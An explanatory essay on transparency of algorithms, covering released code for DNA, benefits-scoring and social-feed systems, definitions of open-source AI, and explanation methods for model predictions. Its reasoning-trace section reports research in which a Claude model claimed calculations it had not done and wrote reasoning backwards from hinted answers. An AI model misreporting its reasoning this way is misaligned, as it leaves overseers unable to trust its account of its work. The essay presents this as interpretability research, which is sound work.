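Publishing code has most clearly succeeded for programs whose rules were written by people. Crime scene samples often contain several people's DNA, and New York City's crime lab built a program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), to estimate how likely it was that a suspect's DNA was in the mixture. Judges saw FST's results for years before any outsider saw its code. ProPublica found that the lab used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017 and successfully opposed defence lawyers who asked the courts for access to the code. One defence lawyer had sought it for several years, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

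That changed with U.S. v. Johnson. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in July 2016 that the code was relevant evidence, at least for a hearing on whether the expert testimony was admissible. She let the defence examine it under a protective order that kept it from the public.

The defence's expert, Nathan Adams, found a function that discarded data under certain circumstances. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* describes the function as contrary to the method the lab had presented in testimony, at conferences and in peer-reviewed articles. The flaw tended to "overestimate the likelihood of guilt", according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). In 2017 Caproni lifted the order at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica put the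 code online.

The function could be found by reading the code because a programmer had written it there, but not by reading the lab's articles, which described a program without it. Reading the code could not show how many of the 1,350 results the function had changed, because that would require rerunning each case with and without it, using the original DNA data. The episode is also better evidence for expert access than for publication, since one expert found the problem while the code was still secret and publication let other people check his finding.

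### The French benefits score

France's family-benefits agency, the CNAF, has scored people since 2010 to find those it may have overpaid. Every recipient of family or housing benefits gets a score between zero and one, with higher scores for higher risk, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). A former director called the algorithm "neutral" and even "the opposite of discrimination", on the grounds that nobody could explain why it had picked out a particular file. The quotations appear in *CAF*, by La Quadrature du Net, the French digital rights group that campaigned for the code's release.

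In late 2022 La Quadrature du Net and another group, Changer de Cap, persuaded France's commission on access to administrative documents that the agency should release earlier versions. La Quadrature du Net eventually received the code for the versions used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018. The agency hid six variables in the first and three in the second, and refused to release the current version.

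Unlike the bank's training program, this code contained the numbers, or weights, that the model had learned. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a household and converts the total, x, into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). In an invented example, a household with a total of −2 scores 0.12. If being a single parent adds 1 to the total, an otherwise identical single-parent household totals −1 and scores 0.27. Anyone with the weights can make this comparison for any kind of household, apart from the effect of the hidden variables.

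The model's inputs included people's family, work and finances, where they lived, and how often they logged in to the agency's website. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* found that the model systematically gave higher scores to single parents, people who receive disability benefits and people who struggle to pay their bills. It was possible after all to explain why the algorithm selected a file.

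The code did not settle whether those groups really received more overpayments, or whether that would make the scoring lawful. A coalition has challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. On 15 January 2026 the agency published its current code, but La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) gives more weight to an internal study from 2025 in which the agency itself recognised discriminatory effects. The coalition has submitted the study to the court. Such a study can draw on the records of real recipients, which nobody outside the agency has.

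### What Twitter published in 2023

Twitter, now X, has released far more code than New York's crime lab or the CNAF, but outsiders have had more trouble learning from it. In March 2023 it published much of the program behind its "For You" feed. The system gathers about 1,500 recent posts for a user, predicts how likely they are to like, repost or reply to each one, and ranks the posts by a weighted sum of those predictions.

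The predictions come from a learned model. Twitter published the code for training it, but not the model or the data, which would have exposed users' behaviour. Narayanan concluded that nobody could use the release to find out why a particular user saw a particular post. Twitter also left out the training code for most of the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts, for fear that people would use the code to evade detection.

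The most useful disclosure was the formula for the weighted sum. Twitter multiplied the predicted chance of a like by 0.5, of a repost by 1 and of a reply by 13.5, so a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Twitter's staff adjust these multipliers often and store them separately from the main code, so the company had to publish them as well.

The code did reveal that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for people who followed them and by 2 for people who didn't. Narayanan warns that this doesn't mean two to four times the audience, because the effect of a higher score depends on the competing posts and on how users react. But the existence of the boost still matters. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, raised the possibility that US regulators could treat boosted posts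 as paid promotion, which Twitter would have to label. It also noted that evidence in the code might count for more than the company's own announcement.

### Following the code back from the feed

X updated this code in July 2023 and September 2025. By the second update it had about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished feed and worked backwards. For each step they asked which program had produced its inputs, and continued until they found the answer in the release or reached something X had not published.

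They reached 13 such dead ends. The largest was the ranking model, which the released code only calls as an outside service. All 30 multipliers had a default value of zero, which would give every post the same score, so X must set the real values somewhere else. X had also begun using its language model Grok to label posts as spam, low quality or "slop". The code shows what happens to a post with such a label but does not define "slop".

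Even so, Bekavac and Mayer could establish several things about the released code:

- It drops every post older than 48 hours before ranking.
- The explicit boosts for paying subscribers no longer run. The ranking model still receives each author's subscription status, with an unknown effect.
- When X turns on a group of Grok labels, one of them marks a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code states that this does not affect recommendations, and no released ranking step uses it. But the code can record how many posts of each kind a given user was shown.

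X's release contained 36 references to settings that it didn't define anywhere, including some for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. All 36 were in old code from 2023 that the 2025 feed never runs, so they are no evidence of what X does now. An auditor who missed this could easily have reported that X was hiding its rules on competitors. Publishing more code can make an audit harder if the developer doesn't mark which parts still run.

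Other researchers have used the release to run experiments. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the 2023 system and simulated it on posts from the 2024 US election. They classified posts by the credibility of the websites linked in them. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of engagement for low-credibility posts and 46 percent for high-credibility ones. When expected likes and replies are added together, many expected likes can make up for few expected replies.

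Changing the multipliers did little to narrow the gap in exposure between the two kinds of post, and sometimes widened it. Scaling down the score of any post unlikely to draw enough replies or quotes did narrow the gap. The result held across 46 variations. The researchers tested the published formula in a simulated network, using their own substitute for the missing model, so the result is good evidence about a design choice but weaker evidence about what real users saw.

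### The 2026 releases

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in which a model based on Grok makes the predictions. It withheld the multipliers, which it had published in 2023, "for security reasons". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. John Thickstun of Cornell said that the release gave a pretence of transparency because nobody could use it for an audit.

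X then filled some of the gaps. In May it added a small pre-trained version of the model and a script that runs every step from finding posts to ranking them. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that in July Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to publish all of its code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the code matches the live system.

The August release went much further than the earlier ones by including the multipliers, more of the filters, and a ranker that people can run outside the company, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began testing a tool that shows users any labels on their account or posts that might limit their reach. This tool is probably more useful to ordinary users than the code. X wants people to be able to "answer for themselves" whether it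 is limiting them, as quoted in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026).

The published multipliers let outsiders see a change of policy. Li and Gao note that X had cut the multiplier for replies from 13.5 to 5. Suppose post A has a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, while the chances for post B are 4 percent and 2 percent. If the multiplier for likes is still 0.5, the cut moves post A above post B.

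| Reply multiplier | Post A | Post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 | 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29 | B |
| 5 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 | A |

None of this proves that X runs the code it publishes. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders can't confirm this for any release just by reading what was published. They would need access to the running system, or a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced a particular result. The reviewers Musk promised could check the running system if X gives them enough access.

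### What the weights add

Outsiders who have a trained model's weights can run it on their own machines and give it any input, as many times as they like, without asking the developer. A researcher could submit a thousand pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers. Her copy stays the same, so others can repeat the test years later, whereas a company can change an online service at any time. She can also inspect the calculations inside the model, or train it further and see what changes.

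Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that publishing model weights lets many teams find and fix flaws. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips that run these models, but it also concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, which makes misuse a serious objection.

What outsiders can't do is read the rule off the weights of a large model. The loan model is easy to read because each of its numbers has one job, and 30 is simply what an applicant gains from having a job but no savings. A neural network, the kind of model behind modern AI, mixes its inputs together before it scores them. Here is a tiny network that gives exactly the same scores as the first bank's model, where max(0, x) means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise:

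score = 20 + 10 × max(0, J + S) + 20 × max(0, J − S) + 40 × max(0, J + S − 1)

An applicant with only a job scores 20 + 10 + 20 + 0 = 50, as before. An applicant with only savings scores 20 + 10 + 0 + 0 = 30, and one with both scores 20 + 20 + 0 + 40 = 80. The formula no longer shows the 30 points for a job, although the model still awards them. A patient reader can work them out here, but nobody can do that by inspecting a network with billions of weights and dozens of layers.

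People therefore have to learn about such a model mostly by testing it, and tests cover only the cases that someone thinks of. The loan example uses two yes-or-no facts, so four applicants cover every possibility. With 40 such facts, it would take about 1.1 trillion applicants.

X (2026) states in the notes to its May release that it has removed every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb from its feed system, and that the Grok-based model does the "heavy lifting". Thickstun complains that this leaves neither the public nor X's own engineers able to understand the system's decisions. The May release includes a small model with only two layers. Outsiders can use it to check how the parts of the system fit together, but its rankings may differ from those of the model that serves real users.

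### Why a rebuilt model may not match

Even if a developer publishes the data, code and weights, an outsider who retrains the model may get different weights. Training a large network usually begins with random numbers, which the program adjusts slightly after each batch of examples. A different starting point or order of batches leads to a different model. The bank's model doesn't have this problem, because it comes from a few subtractions.

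Developers can record the random choices and the order, but computers also round numbers, so a sum can depend on which numbers are added first. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100.4 becomes 100, and adding the second 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which becomes 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they split each sum among thousands of small processors, and the order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the version of the software or which processor finishes first. Each rounding difference is tiny, but every later adjustment builds on it.

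Missing materials, such as linked web pages that have since disappeared, cause larger differences. People who rewrite a program from its published description also make slightly different choices. Bekavac and Mayer cite research by Hidasi and Czapp in which recommendation systems' results changed materially depending on whose version of the same method the researchers used. Single decisions can also be hard to reproduce. X stores the label that Grok gives a post, but an auditor who runs Grok again on that post may get a different label, even with the right prompt and weights.

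For these reasons, a failed match is poor evidence that a developer lied about its training data. A rebuilt model with nearly the same test scores is decent evidence that the published recipe works. But the developer could still have left a few thousand documents out of the release, since their effect might be smaller than the ordinary variation between two runs. If the developer published checkpoints, an outsider can start from one, train briefly on the published data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint before small differences have had much time to grow.

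### The dispute over "open source AI"

People disagree about how much of this a developer must publish before calling a model open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them. It requires only information about the training data, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any it can't share, and list where others can get the parts that are public or for sale.

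The OSI gave several reasons for not requiring the data. The law in many countries lets developers train on material that they may not redistribute. Hospitals can't publish patients' records, so a rule requiring all the data would exclude any medical model trained on those records. People can also adapt a finished model without its original data, by training it further on data of their own. And a dataset that is public today may not stay public. Pythia, one of the models that passed the OSI's trial of the definition, was trained on a collection called the Pile. In 2023 the collection's host took down part of it, a set of pirated books, after a complaint. Under a rule requiring all the data, Pythia might then have stopped being open source, although the model had not changed.

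Critics reply that the definition gives up what made open source useful. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, argued that it erodes the meaning of the term. Open source has traditionally meant supplying a program in the form its own developers would use to change it. For a learned model, that form includes the training data. Someone who has only a description of the data can't remove a biased set of records and train the model again. The "skilled person" test is also vague, and a company can make its data unshareable by signing a restrictive contract for it.

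The Free Software Foundation accepts that there can be good moral reasons to withhold medical records, as in the hospital example, and that using a model trained on them may be justified, but it would still not call such a model free. This seems right as far as the label is concerned, because outsiders can't study the records however good the hospital's reason for withholding them. The OSI's stronger argument is the practical one that developers have little reason to try for a label almost nobody can earn.

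Meta objected on different grounds, saying that no single definition of open-source AI existed. It had called its Llama models open source while restricting who could use them and publishing little about their data.

The disagreement continued after the definition came out. In 2025 a developer at Debian, a large volunteer project that distributes free software, proposed a vote on treating models released without their training data as non-free, but withdrew the proposal before members voted. In 2026 companies still use the term "open source" as they like. X calls its releases open source, and most of what it published in January carried a standard open-source licence. But a release without the model would fail both the OSI's definition and the stricter one.

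In practice, the two sides agree about most models. Large companies' open-weight models generally fail both tests because they come without complete training code or a full account of the data. Fully open models such as Olmo 3 and Apertus come close to passing both. The models that passed the OSI's trial had all been trained on public datasets. The dispute therefore matters mainly for developers who would publish everything except data they can't share, and there are few of them so far.

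### Grading a release part by part

Two projects give a more detailed answer than yes or no to whether a model is open. White, Haddad and colleagues proposed the Model Openness Framework in 2024, and the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, now supports it. The framework lists the parts of a release and sorts models into three classes according to which parts are available under a suitable open licence. Each class includes all the requirements of the one below it. The table applies the framework's main requirements to Olmo 3.

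| Class | What it adds | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model (lowest) | Architecture, final weights, test results, documentation of the model and data | Published |
| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data | Published |
| I, Open Science (highest) | Training data, code for preparing them, and a research paper | Published |

Olmo 3 therefore qualifies for Class I. A model with open weights and good documentation but no training code would get no higher than Class III, and one whose licence forbids some uses would not qualify even for Class III. The framework makes an exception for training data, which it accepts under any licence or none, because developers often don't own the text they train on. A developer that publishes its training data but not its testing code gets no credit for the data and stays in Class III, the same class as one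 that publishes neither.

The European Open Source AI Index, run by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, marks 14 features of each model as open, partly open or closed. The features cover availability, documentation and access. The index rates the base model, which has learned from a large body of text, separately from the version people use, which has had further training. This matters because a company may describe the first round of training at length and disclose nothing about the second.

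Olmo 3 does as well as a model can on availability, because the data and weights for both stages are public, as is the training code. It does less well on documentation, because the Index gives separate marks for a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper, and Olmo 3 came out with only a long technical report. A buyer can learn something about outside scrutiny from the documentation mark, but not whether she can retrain the model. Since two models with similar totals can differ on the one feature she needs, she has to look at the separate marks.

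Developers can enter their own models in the framework's online tool, while the Index's researchers and contributors assess models from public evidence. The Index's approach is slower, but it makes it harder for a company to get credit for publishing a nearly empty file.

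## How is a single prediction explained?

A bank could publish its data, code and weights and still leave an applicant unsure why it refused her. Suppose she has no permanent job and no savings, and the bank's model gives her a score of 20 when she needs 50. If the model is a formula as short as 20 + 30J + 10S + 20JS, where J (permanent job) and S (savings) are each 1 or 0, she could work out the reason herself. Most models are far too large for people to read directly, so engineers use a *post-hoc explanation*, which they compute after the fact. The common methods give different explanations for this applicant's score, and the loan model is small enough for us to see why.

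### Dividing the blame with Shapley values

A *feature attribution* assigns each input a number for how much it raised or lowered a prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payoff.

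The method needs a second applicant for comparison, such as one with both a job and savings who scores 80, 60 points more than the first. To divide the 60 points among the facts that differ, the method changes the second applicant's facts one at a time until they match the first's.

| Order of change | Scores along the way | Due to the job | Due to savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job first | 80, 30, 20 | −50 | −10 |
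| Savings first | 80, 50, 20 | −30 | −30 |
| Average | | −40 | −20 |

The order matters because 20 of the points go only to people who have both a job and savings, so whichever fact changes first removes them. Averaging over the two orders splits those 20 points equally, so the job accounts for −40 and savings for −20.

With n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T and i) − v(T) ]

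The sum runs over every set T of the other inputs, and |T| is the number of inputs in T. v(T) is the score when the inputs in T have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in T change before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always ½, so the job's share is ½(30 − 80) + ½(20 − 50) = −40, as in the table. With 20 inputs, there are about a million combinations to score, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

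Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only rule with all three of these attractive properties. The shares add up to the whole gap. A missing input, which here means a fact on which the two applicants don't differ, gets no share. And if a model changes so that an input matters more, that input's share never falls.

These properties don't determine whom to compare her with, and that choice can reverse the explanation. If she is compared with an applicant who has only savings and scores 30, the job accounts for 0, because neither of them has one, and savings account for −10.

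| Compared with | Their score | Due to the job | Due to savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | −40 | −20 |
| Job only | 50 | −30 | 0 |
| Savings only | 30 | 0 | −10 |
| Average of all four kinds | 45 | −17.5 | −7.5 |

Every row is correct, so a bank that wanted to draw attention away from its rule about jobs could pick the third row and truthfully tell her that savings explain the whole difference.

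SHAP usually compares a person with the average over a group. The last row does this, assuming that the four kinds are equally common. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the average may match no real case. Nobody can score 45 under this model, so it is odd to explain her score by how it differs from 45. *Do not explain without context* (2021) explained one real credit applicant's score by comparison with all applicants, then with only those who defaulted, and then with only those who repaid. The importance of the variables changed with the group. *The Explanation Game* (2019) proposes that the person who receives the explanation should choose the comparison. That seems right, although she would need to know that there was a choice.

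Software can also fill in the unknown inputs in different ways. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the expected score given the facts known so far. Suppose everyone without a job lives in the north of a town and everyone with one lives in the south. Her address then predicts her score as well as her job does, so SHAP assigns both an equal share of the blame, even though the bank's formula doesn't include address. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that methods in use could assign blame to inputs a model never uses, and argued that the many versions make the uniqueness result meaningless. They recommend comparing with one named case, as in the first three rows of the table.

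### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the model with a simpler one that behaves similarly for people like the applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps. The software makes many altered copies of her application, asks the model to score each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a straight-line formula g by minimising

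Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the model's score for an altered copy z, π(z) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), so it shrinks with the distance D from her real application, and the engineer sets how fast by choosing σ.

The loan model has only four possible cases, so sampling is unnecessary. But no straight line passes through all four scores (20, 30, 50 and 80), and the best-fitting line depends on the weights.

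| Weights for neither, one, both | Fitted line | Her score on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 15 + 40J + 20S | 15 |
| 1, ½, ¼ | 17.8 + 36.7J + 16.7S | 17.8 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 20 + 30J + 10S | 20 |

A job appears to be worth 40 points when the fit weights all four cases equally, and 30 when it leaves out the most distant case. The second fit is exactly right for the remaining three cases, but it predicts 60 instead of 80 for someone with both features. The equal-weight fit is 5 points off for everyone, including the applicant it is meant to explain.

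Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that turn this fit into Shapley values. The line must pass exactly through the applicant and the comparison case, which gives 20 + 40J + 20S here. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, add that such local models can give very different estimates even with just one input, and doubt that the models are much use to anyone but programmers.

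Explanations of single predictions can be very useful to programmers. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right 94 percent of the time, but their method, LIME, showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99 percent of the posts containing "Posting" were about atheism, so the program would probably have failed on text from other sources. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if a model curves sharply even close to the case in question, there may be no straight line that describes it faithfully.

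### Naming a change that would have helped

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different outcome. For this applicant, the explanation is "We refused you because you have no permanent job. With one, you would have scored 50 and we would have approved you."

Wachter and colleagues find such changes by searching for an altered application x′ that minimises

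λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the score she needs and d is the distance from her real application x. The software raises λ until the new score is close enough to the target. If distance is the number of facts changed, the search has four candidates.

| Change | New score | Squared gap from 50 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 900 | 0 |
| Savings | 30 | 400 | 1 |
| Job | 50 | 0 | 1 |
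| Both | 80 | 900 | 2 |

The job alone has a total of 1 whatever λ is, and it wins as soon as λ is more than 1/900.

With more varied inputs, someone has to decide how to compare a change in income with a change in age. Wachter and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. For a student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3, they searched for the nearest application with an average prediction. When they measured distance in raw units, they got a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible, and an exam score of 20.6. When they scaled each input by how much it varies between students, they got 2.9 and 34.1. For everyday use, they suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the middle value. If the deviation for income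 is £10,000, a £5,000 raise counts as 0.5.

The attribution divides up the score, while the counterfactual concerns the decision, so the two can seem to disagree. Her lack of savings accounted for 20 points of the gap between her and the applicant who has both, yet getting savings would have left her at 30 and still refused. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that Shapley values for a model's score and for its accept-or-reject decision can disagree even about which input matters most. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, comparing her with the applicant who has both gives the job −1 and savings 0. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) combines the methods by using counterfactuals as the baseline. Compared with the nearest approved version of herself, who has only a job, she gets −30 for the job and 0 for savings.

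For someone who wants a loan, the counterfactual is usually the better explanation, but it may name something she can't change. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several. This bank can't offer a real alternative, because every route to approval includes a job. A counterfactual also mentions only some of the factors that matter. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which is good evidence that the network used race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, just as this applicant's letter doesn't show that savings affect her score.

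### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining a model's predictions after the fact is a mistake for serious decisions. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should instead use an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. A post-hoc explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. The bank, for instance, could drop its formula and approve anyone with a permanent job, and all four kinds of applicant would get the same answer as now. An explanation that matches in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

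The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee, for example, write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin calls it a myth that this is necessarily so, particularly when the data are a table of meaningful facts. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. A program called CORELS found three rules that did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida:

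- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of (share of errors) + λ × (number of rules). If λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only when the rule removes at least one error per hundred cases. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but it took less than a minute here.

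Short models also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 percent of answers and the errors are independent, a form with 130 answers has a 73 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error, compared with about 3 percent for a form with three answers.

COMPAS is a slightly awkward example for Rudin's case because the obstacle to understanding it is secrecy. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could follow it if the company published it.

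In other comparisons, the gap in performance between interpretable and black-box models varies. *XNNTab* (2025) scored models from 0 to 1 on seven tables of data. On one table, the best black-box model scored 0.815 and logistic regression, the method behind the French benefits score, scored 0.782. On another, the scores were 0.942 and 0.476. The paper's own interpretable network scored 0.795 and 0.878 on the same two tables, so a better interpretable method can close much of a large gap. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which interpretable models lost only a little accuracy, and a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

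Rudin would reply that comparing models on a fixed dataset misses the main benefit of interpretability. When she helped predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came after the team could read its models, notice errors in the data and correct them. Her argument is plausible, but such gains depend on skilled analysts and time, which she concedes many organisations lack. Some interpretable methods also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compared 16 of them on 216 datasets, calls this an "interpretability tax".

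It is also unclear which models count as interpretable. Many researchers accept additive models, which draw a curve for each input, or a contour map for each pair, and add up the results. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the maps are often so irregular that a practitioner can't check them against what is known about the subject. Koike's simpler shapes were nearly as accurate as the irregular ones. Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues (2021), in *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms*, say that even a readable model needs someone to translate it for its audience. The policy study found no inherent advantage for interpretable models in explaining decisions.

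Rudin proposes a rule against using a black box for certain important decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also offers a weaker version, in which anyone introducing a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker version is probably more practical, because the gap in accuracy varies so much between datasets and only the developer can measure it. For images, sound and text, however, neural networks are well ahead. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes them as generally the best models where data are plentiful, while additive models stay competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. Nobody has an interpretable model that can write and reason like a large language model, so people have to explain large language models some other way.

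### The model's own reasoning

A *reasoning trace* is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. The model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so the model can use an intermediate result it has written in later steps. The trace is therefore part of the calculation, but it shows none of the extensive computing that goes into each token.

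Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compared what one of the company's Claude models wrote with signs of what it was computing. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the intermediate step it wrote down also appeared in its internal computation. When researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they hinted at an answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that led to that answer.

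An explanation that the model gives afterwards is weaker still. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Inside the model, one path had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. The model had presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations, but learned to do it separately.

Newer models may also write out less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. To find out how often a reasoning trace is misleading, researchers need tests of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the prediction.

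### The examples behind an answer

A prediction can also be explained by the training examples that shaped it. Suppose the applicant's score is 20 because two of the bank's ten past borrowers with neither a job nor savings repaid. Removing one of the two who repaid would lower her score to 11.1 (1 in 9), while removing one of the eight who didn't would raise it to 22.2 (2 in 9). Borrowers who had a job or savings don't affect her score.

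No developer can retrain a large language model once for every document. An *influence function* instead estimates the effect of leaving out a document by calculating how the prediction would start to change if that document counted slightly less. In the bank's case, it estimates that leaving out a borrower who repaid would lower the applicant's prediction by (100 − 20) / 10 = 8 points, while the true figure is 8.9. For a borrower who didn't repay, it estimates an increase of 2 points instead of 2.2. For models with billions of weights, the calculation needs further shortcuts that make the estimates rougher.

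Outsiders can use influence functions only if the training data are public, as they were for the Georgia Tech team's work on Olmo 3. For tables, a more direct option is a model that predicts from the most similar past cases and can therefore list them. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares this to how doctors and lawyers check a decision against earlier cases.

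### Tracing the computation inside

Researchers can also try to follow the calculation. The tiny network that reproduces the loan scores has three hidden units. For an applicant with both a job and savings, they take the values 2, 0 and 1, and add 20, 0 and 40 points to the starting 20. A researcher who tried all four kinds of applicant would find that the third unit is active only for people who have both, and could label it "both". The researcher could test that label by switching the unit off, which should lower this applicant's score from 80 to 40. For the refused applicant, all three units are at zero, which is an accurate account of the computation but wouldn't help her much.

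In a language model, a single unit, or neuron, often responds to several things that seem unrelated. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a method that works around this problem. It produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps between a prompt and the next token.

1. They train a replacement for the model's neurons. It has many more units, called features, of which only a few are active at once, and many of these respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. In a small test model, the most likely next token was the same with the replacement as without it in about half of cases.
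2. They correct the replacement for one prompt by adding back whatever it got wrong, as error terms that nobody can interpret. They also hold fixed the model's attention, which moves information between words. The output for that prompt now matches the original exactly.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. If "Texas" has an activity of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a strength of 3, it contributes 6.
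4. They remove the parts with little effect on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.
5. They label what remains, group similar features, and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" led to "say Austin". There was also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The change had the effect they predicted, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram.

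Like LIME, an attribution graph is a linear explanation that holds near one input. It takes the model's attention as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among those successes. Anthropic estimated that each prompt takes a few hours of human work, even when it is only tens of words long.

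### Progress in 2026

Computers now do more of this work. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that computing each graph takes from seconds to a minute or two for open models with up to 14 billion weights. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes images as well as text, though human experts still derive the final circuit. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), language models did much of the labelling and grouping, in a test on one model and a limited set of tasks.

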